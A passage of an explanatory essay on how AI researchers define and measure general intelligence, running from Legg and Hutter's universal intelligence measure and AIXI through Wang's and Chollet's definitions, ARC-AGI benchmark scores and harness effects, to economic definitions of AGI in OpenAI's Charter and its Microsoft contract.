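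The weights can't all be equal, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer the simpler rule to do better on average.

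An environment's complexity doesn't determine how hard it is. For example, a complex environment is very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the same weights as in the formula. For example, it initially considers an environment of 2 bits eight times as likely as one of 5 bits. It updates these probabilities as observations come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because Υ is the expected reward under the same weights that AIXI uses. No computer could run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical upper limit.

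Legg and Hutter also rank some simpler agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue would do extremely well at chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight because it is fairly complex. In other environments, Deep Blue would fail to exploit even trivial patterns.

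They are unsure how people would score, but suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. A machine could therefore have more universal intelligence than any person and still be unable to hold a conversation in English. On this definition, general intelligence doesn't require every human ability, and an agent doesn't need a minimum score to count as general.

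### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets all the available reward in the first and none in the others. A broader agent gets half the available reward in the first and all of it in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Broader agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
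| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.16** |

The specialist scores higher, even though the broader agent can do something useful in all three environments. Environment A has eight times the weight of B and 256 times the weight of C, so half the reward in A is worth more than the full reward in both B and C. The formula gives a broad agent a high score only if the agent's range includes the simplest environments. Deep Blue scores low partly because it specialised in chess, which is a complex environment.

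Swapping the complexities of A and B, so that A has 5 bits and B has 2, lowers the specialist's score to about 0.03 and raises the broader agent's to about 0.27, even though both agents behave as before. The ranking reverses because the descriptions of the two environments changed in length.

### The choice of reference machine

Such a swap is possible because a program's length depends on the language it's written in. Chess takes many lines in most programming languages, but it would take one word in a language with a built-in "chess" command. Calculating K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program written in its own language.

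For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. A program for one machine will run on another if it comes with a translator program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. This fixed addition is unimportant for very long strings. But complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, as in the toy case, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

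Hutter himself helped prove how serious this can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take the first action of any version of AIXI, say going left. They then define an environment in which going left leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and anything else leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. On some reference machine, this environment has 99.9% of the weight, so that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right scores at least 0.999.

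They use a similar construction to show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. The choice of reference machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because its starting assumptions depend on it. A bad choice can make AIXI almost certain that departing from a particular routine will send it to hell. It then follows the routine for as long as the expected rewards aren't close to zero, and it never discovers its mistake because it never tries anything else. For example, it might correctly predict only a third of the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones, when random guessing would get half right.

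Without the weights, the ranking would disappear. One agent would then count as better than another only if it did at least as well in every computable environment and better in some, and Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this condition. Wherever one agent does better than another, they can construct a different environment that rewards the second agent's choice and punishes the first's.

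Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that their definition depends on the choice of reference machine, and suggested using only simple ones. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to define "simple" without already having a machine to measure it with. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines based on how easily each one can simulate the others, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution.

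Another proposal accepts only machines that need only a short translator to and from a standard one. Someone still has to choose the standard, and the requirement excludes less than it seems. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine unless its expected reward drops below 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the routine is simple.

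A third reply is to let agents practise. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that AIXI would do well on any reference machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. It would presumably learn to stop going left after ending up in hell a few times. This is a good answer to a rigged test, but it may not help an agent whose own assumptions stop it from exploring.

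Legg and Veness also consider using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. This would make the scores more useful, but they would measure intelligence in our world rather than across all possible worlds. The formula covers every computable task, but the choice of reference machine determines how much each skill counts, and people can still disagree about those weights.

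### Computability and limited resources

Even after choosing a reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They give the example of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit, although no one can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a particular chatbot is more intelligent than a particular person, because they would have to use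 an approximation of the formula.

A related objection is that AIXI has unlimited computing power, while people and real machines have limited time and memory. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They argue that if the limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation a worthwhile goal for engineers, but a different quantity from intelligence itself. Υ does depend on how quickly an agent learns from experience, which is closer to what Chollet measures.

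This position can count a machine that only looks up its responses as intelligent, which many people will find odd. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary program can score almost as well as AIXI by storing AIXI's first several moves for every possible situation in an enormous table. The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar table, with answers to every possible conversation, to argue that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that their definition would count Block's machine as intelligent, because they care only about how well it works. They also reject an objection from the No Free Lunch theorem, since the theorem applies when all problems have equal weight and their definition weights problems unequally.

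### Attempts to build a test

In 1998, before the formula appeared, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the first usable test in this tradition. Their C-test consists of letter sequences with calculated complexities. The next letter after a, d, g, j is m, and this item has a complexity of 9. A harder item, with a complexity of 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because two sequences alternate. The test also takes into account how long a program runs, to make complexity computable. People got reasonable results on the test, but it only requires them to observe and predict, not to explore or act.

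In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive version, the anytime intelligence test. They intended it for any system, biological or artificial, fast or slow, at any level of ability. The test adjusts its difficulty to the system taking it. The examiner can stop at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggested balancing the rewards so that an agent acting at random scores zero. This gives the scale a natural baseline, which the original formula lacks because even an agent that does nothing earns some reward in environments that reward every agent.

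In 2011 they and other colleagues tried a simplified version on people and a program. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments' random structure suits algorithms better than people. If they are right, the choice of environments can affect whether a simple algorithm scores as well as a person.

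Legg and Veness's own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is closer to the formula. They generate random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random events. Each program is an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so shorter programs get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

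They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored zero, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action did better, three versions of Q-learning did better still, and a rough approximation of AIXI scored highest. The AIXI approximation learned slowly and lost its advantage in shorter trials. Its score rose with more computation for planning.

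The agents' ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered the size of the alphabet or the way BF programs deliver rewards. This is some evidence that a natural reference machine can give sensible results, but all the variants were closely based on one language, and all the agents were small learning programs. A test that ranks these agents correctly might still be a poor way to compare a person and a language model, whose strengths depend on knowledge of a world that random BF programs don't resemble.

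### Wang's definition and the case for task success

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, work in real time and be open to tasks that nobody anticipated. Someone running a busy restaurant kitchen is in this position. Her attention is limited, orders arrive while she is dealing with others, and a customer may ask for a dish she has never cooked. She can't work out the perfect response, so she uses her experience to do the best she can in the time available.

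For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a program that sorts lists. A fixed ability may well work better in a stable environment. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but not so quickly that past experience becomes worthless. An adaptation that was reasonable given past experience counts as intelligent even if it turns out badly.

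The two definitions disagree most about extreme cases. A sorting program has a tiny but positive Υ, but Wang says it has no intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible Υ, but it doesn't meet Wang's condition of insufficient resources. He says people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He points out that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and doesn't call it wrong, but he thinks it is further than his own from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

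Wang also objects that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This objection is less convincing, because their environments can respond to everything the agent has done so far. The underlying rules stay the same, but an agent can, for instance, burn down a bridge and find it gone later.

Under Wang's definition, an AI doesn't need any particular human ability to be intelligent. He expects an intelligent machine to behave differently from people because its experience is different. NARS, the reasoning system he designed around the definition, starts with few skills and is meant to acquire more. This makes it hard to test, since a machine built only to pass an IQ test could pass without being able to learn anything else.

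Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with too little knowledge is a mark of intelligence, but argue that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. "Resilient Experts" have so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they rarely run short. A bee, for example, can navigate by landmarks, by the sun, by polarised light when it is cloudy, and by keeping track of its own movements. "Fragile Geniuses" do something impressive but cope badly with uncertainty, like a brilliant composer who can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Crosby and Shevlin say that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build shelter without modern society. They propose that the definition give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

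Wang can partly answer the bee example. His assumption applies to a system's overall situation, so a bee can have all it needs for navigation and still face shortages elsewhere. He also distinguishes adaptation within a lifetime from evolution, and much of the bee's equipment is inherited. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate the first point and ask us to imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. It would be strange to call such an expert unintelligent just because it had nothing left to learn. The composer is a problem for Legg and Hutter too. If he fails at simple everyday tasks, his symphonies will add very little to his Υ, much as chess adds little to Deep Blue's. Giving more credit for difficult tasks would raise his score, but it would also raise Deep Blue's, so such a definition would need another way to distinguish a genius from a narrow machine.

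*On the universal definition of intelligence* uses four criteria that Wang took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. It applies them to six definitions, including reward maximisation and adaptation, and comes closest to accepting the ability to predict. It doesn't fully accept that definition because prediction alone doesn't explain how an agent benefits from what it predicts. For example, someone who forecasts rain perfectly but never takes an umbrella still gets wet. The paper therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which says that intelligence combines making accurate predictions with benefiting from them.

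Leike and Hutter's results support the second half of this claim. A version of AIXI that avoids leaving its routine still learns to predict the consequences of that routine correctly, but it misses better rewards elsewhere. "Benefit" is also hard to define exactly, because how much an agent gains from its predictions depends on the situations it meets. Anyone using the hypothesis to compare a person with a machine would still have to choose those situations.

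## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience. He argues against measuring skill itself, even across many tasks, because a developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by giving it more data or building in the answers, and neither helps with a task that nobody prepared it for. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, adds up an agent's success without adjusting for the knowledge and experience behind it.

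### How developers buy skill

A person who plays chess well is almost certainly intelligent in other ways too, because she must have used some general ability to learn it. This inference doesn't work for machines. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its engineers had done the thinking and written the results into the program. Chollet says that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

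The other way to make a program skilled is to give it a lot of data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could play very well, but it would still have no good way to choose a move in a situation unlike any it had stored. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much this way. One of them, OpenAI Five, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can play well with a new character on the first try.

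Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. He therefore thinks critics have a point when they say "that's not thinking" whenever a machine masters something, a response that others complain about.

### The parts of the measure

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

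The tasks in the average make up the system's scope. Chollet accepts that choosing these tasks and assigning each a value is subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks outside human experience. Skill is how well the system does a task after training. In practice, Chollet sets a pass mark for each task, and a system that reaches it only some of the time gets partial credit.

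Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts training. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long, but someone who could copy from the system's initial contents would need to write only 30 bits. Copying saves 70% of the length, so the system's priors for that task are 0.7. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so storing a cookbook in a chess program would barely change its priors for chess.

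Experience is the new and relevant information that the system receives during training. A repeated example counts as experience only if the system did not learn what it showed the first time.

Generalisation difficulty is how much a system has to go beyond the simplest rule that fits its training. In Chollet's example, a program learns to label points on a line as true or false from two training points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but this mislabels a test point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would label it correctly. The difficulty is 0 if the simplest training rule also passes the test, and rises towards 1 as that rule becomes less useful. Chollet also accounts for anything the developer built in. If the developer built in the whole solution,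 the difficulty is close to 0, and so is the system's intelligence score for that task, however skilled it is.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, these quantities all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet uses the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests.

The number of examples a learner needs isn't enough to show how intelligent it is, because the knowledge it started with also matters. Suppose two learners reach the same skill, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If each example counts as one unit of experience and both learners started with priors worth 90 units, their totals are 100 and 10,090, so the first learner scores about 100 times higher. But if the first learner's programmer had built in knowledge worth 9,990 examples and the second learner had started with nothing, both totals would be 10,000. The first learner would then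 have no advantage, and would probably score lower, because its built-in knowledge would also reduce the generalisation difficulty.

### Why Chollet thinks human intelligence is only partly general

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from their results. Yet the fittest person alive would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved for, including climbing Everest, but they are still specialised for a tiny part of the universe.

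He thinks the same is true of minds. Given a few points on a map, people can find close to the shortest route through them by eye. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a program that went to the farthest remaining point each time. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

For Chollet, "general" therefore means covering the range of tasks in human experience. He rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one absolute scale for all possible agents, and argues that a useful test has to start from human tasks and from knowledge like what people are born with. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run such tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On this definition, an AGI must be able to learn every human skill with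 no more practice than a person would need, but it doesn't have to possess them all when it is switched on. The definition makes no exception for physical skills, though the foundation's tests don't include any.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids before and after some change. In one puzzle, the "before" grid has the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the "after" grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and then rebounds. The test-taker has to work out this rule, then draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, cell by cell.

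The puzzles have no words, arrows or other symbols that people have to learn. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. This is the knowledge that objects persist and push one another and that some things act towards goals, along with the basics of small numbers and shapes. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. He admitted that he hadn't shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, and that someone might find an unintelligent shortcut to solving the puzzles.

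The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation came to suspect that AI companies' training data included many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta while solving a puzzle, although the testers had given it only the numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC.

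ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions. She has to experiment to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. Chollet had suggested an interactive format in 2019, because counting how much feedback a test-taker needs would come closer to his definition of intelligence than marking answers right or wrong.

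Each level is scored by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight, and a level the AI doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This does not show that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

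### Scores since 2020

On ARC-AGI-1, the best competition score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. By November 2026, several commercial models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% the following year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% outside the competition.

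Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The table separates models run with a standard harness, which is the same for every company, from models run with an adapter that uses their own provider's memory features.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
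| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Better memory features don't explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard column also went from 0.5% to 81.2%. The foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's July score, which nearly quadrupled the previous record, to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

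### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new frame of the game and passes on the model's move. In the standard harness, Astra kept any notes it wrote but lost its private reasoning after every move. The adapter preserved that reasoning between requests and summarised long histories to make them fit.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum reasoning effort and a cost of about $26,000. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting and a cost of about $19,000. A separate adapter run at maximum effort scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The human median includes only people who completed the level.

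OpenAI had described the underlying problem in July. After each move, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again using only its past moves and brief notes, and the harness deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. With reasoning off, the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

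A score on this test therefore reflects both the model and its harness. If a person forgot her train of thought after every move and could consult only her own notes, her result would show how well she takes notes as well as how quickly she learns. Chollet's formal definition favours the adapter, because his "intelligent system" includes an internal state that it updates as it learns, and a harness that deletes part of that state changes the system being tested.

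The foundation keeps the standard harness because it lets testers compare companies' models on equal terms, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. It also worries that people will put their own intelligence into a harness. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. This worry applies much less to the adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. Still, the Astra score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many reports used.

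It can also be unclear which part of a system has learned a new skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write down confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files as they play. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card. Playing the games didn't change the model itself, so only the model and files together had acquired a skill, and deleting the files would erase what the agents had learned.

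OpenAI suggested at Astra's release that AGI might have arrived, but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. This caution follows from the foundation's definition, since doing well at 55 small games is only modest evidence that a system can learn any skill a human can. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

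### Whether a model's training counts as experience

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the training it had beforehand. Chollet's formula includes that training, because anything a model knows before it starts a task is a prior, and the denominator adds priors to experience. A model can therefore get a perfect score for using few actions without getting one for intelligence as he defines it. Nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge Astra already had when it started these games. Any human testers who had played video games before had the same kind of advantage.

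The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects to how much data and computing power current models use. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This is a higher standard than human-level efficiency.

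Chollet's formula supports only part of this complaint. It counts task-relevant data against a system but leaves out computing power, time and energy, which Chollet says other measures might include. People still cost far less. Astra's best run cost an average of about $340 per game across the 55 games in the test set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

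One reply to Bach is that evolution helped people a great deal too, by giving them assumptions about objects, space and other minds. Chollet himself says that these assumptions are why people learn so efficiently. If a model's training counts against its intelligence, a person's evolved assumptions presumably should too. Chollet argues that this inheritance is fairly small, because natural selection passes on information slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. Much of this core knowledge is ancient and shared with other primates, so it can't contain much about algebra or the piano.

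For both people and models, the formula counts the relevant information they start with, regardless of how they got it, so it doesn't matter how many ancestors a person had or how many web pages a model was trained on. This weakens any objection based purely on the size of the training data, though an objection based on the information the model already had about similar games is still a good one.

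Chollet doesn't count innate strategies for learning as priors, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. If evolution gave people a good way of forming and testing guesses, that counts as part of their intelligence. A model may also have picked up general ways of learning in training, and to be consistent, those should count as part of its intelligence too. Chollet admits that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is subjective. Whether Astra's developers made it more intelligent or only more skilled depends partly on where one draws that line.

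Some researchers avoid the problem by using very little data. CompressARC, which won an ARC Prize award in 2025, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without earlier training or outside data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and argues that data efficiency should be judged separately from the results of large language models. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger relied on priors instead. They built core knowledge into a program with no neural network, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

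Such systems could score higher on the formula than much more capable ones. Suppose a small system solves 30% of the tasks with priors and experience totalling 0.2, and a large one solves 98% with a total of 0.9. If everything else is equal, the small system scores 1.5 and the large one about 1.1. Chollet would not accept this ranking, because he says a fair comparison needs a shared set of tasks and a level of skill that both systems can reach. His rule avoids an odd result, but it leaves no way to rank a system that can do a little with few priors and little experience against one that needs much more of both but can do nearly everything.

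### The slow learner who knows a great deal

A doctor might take twenty years to learn what her colleagues learned in ten, and then make the best diagnoses in the hospital. Chollet's measure would give her a low score, much as the army's tests gave low scores to Boring's competent surgeons, but most people would hesitate to call her unintelligent. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence "reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency", but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

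Chollet says he wanted a definition that researchers could use to build more flexible systems, and that his isn't the one true definition and doesn't cover every aspect of intelligence. He could add that diagnosing an unfamiliar combination of symptoms is a new task, so if the doctor does it well, she learns more efficiently than her years of study suggest. This reply is reasonable if her cases really are new to her. If she succeeds only because she has seen every case before, Chollet would attribute her success to skill rather than intelligence.

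How much slow learning matters also depends on the supply of examples. A machine that needs 10,000 games to learn what a person learns in ten can play them overnight, and its owner may never notice the difference. But if a new disease has only twelve known patients, a machine that learns this slowly can't get the examples it needs.

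## General intelligence as the ability to do most paid work

Employers usually care more about how well a job gets done than about how much practice the worker needed to learn it. Some AI researchers and companies likewise define general intelligence by performance. They consider a machine generally intelligent if it can do enough of the work that people are paid to do.

### Nilsson's employment test

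In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. The fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. His sample list includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody could ever automate all of those, and replied that "humans do all of those things".

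Nilsson then changed the test so that it depends on whether we could automate a job, not on whether anyone has. Part of his reason, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), is that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. The change also means that a machine can pass the test for paralegal work even if every law firm keeps its human paralegals.

MIRI, a research institute that studies advanced AI, suggested running the employment test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The employment test therefore compares a machine with a whole workforce, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one well-educated adult.

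### The OpenAI Charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Highly autonomous" can reasonably be read to mean that the system needs about as much supervision as a competent person in the same job. This excludes a tax program that fills in a form only after an accountant has sorted the receipts, but presumably not every system that asks for help, since good employees ask their managers questions too.

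"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a machine that only equalled human translators would meet his standard but not the Charter's. But the Charter doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat typical translators or the best ones, or whether speed and cost count. For example, a machine that drafts slightly worse contracts than lawyers do, at a hundredth of the price, might take most of their customers.

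OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. According to Fortune (2025), it had publicly defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This definition includes systems that only match humans, and it leaves out physical work. In a 2019 post, OpenAI described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. That standard is much higher and has nothing to do with pay.

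"Most paid work" could mean most jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Imagine an economy with 60 carers who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 engineers who earn $50,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the engineers but none of the carers would be an AGI if we measure work by wages, since engineers earn 62.5% of the total, but not if we measure it by jobs, since they hold only 40% of them.

How "economically valuable" work is depends on where and when we measure prices. A haircut costs far more in Zurich than in Nairobi, so work done mainly in rich countries makes up a larger share of the world's pay than of its labour. AI can also change prices. If the AI in the example lowers the total price of the same engineering work from $2 million to $500,000, engineering becomes only 29% of the economy. The AI then no longer does most of the valuable work, although it is as capable as before.

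### Why define intelligence by work

Despite these gaps, the economic approach has advantages. A government planning for unemployment needs to know how much work machines can do, and the Charter's definition is about that. The approach also avoids the worry that human mental tests, such as digit span, may not predict the same things about machines as about people, because work such as preparing a company's accounts matters whether or not it predicts anything else.

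Another advantage is that researchers can check the definition against job data. Governments publish statistics on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The American database O*NET lists the tasks each occupation involves.

The definition also doesn't require every human ability, so a system that has no sense of smell or writes bad poetry could qualify. It does require some breadth, because no system could do most of today's paid work with a single skill. People can use the definition without first agreeing on a list of mental abilities.

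### The definition in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

A great deal of money depended on this definition in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The original 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is the same except that it refers to "systems". The difference could matter, because a thousand narrow programs might together meet the Charter's definition even if no single program met the contract's.

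The companies reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI in 2023. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder describes the threshold as supplementing the wording about work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The companies' later announcements about the partnership don't mention the threshold.

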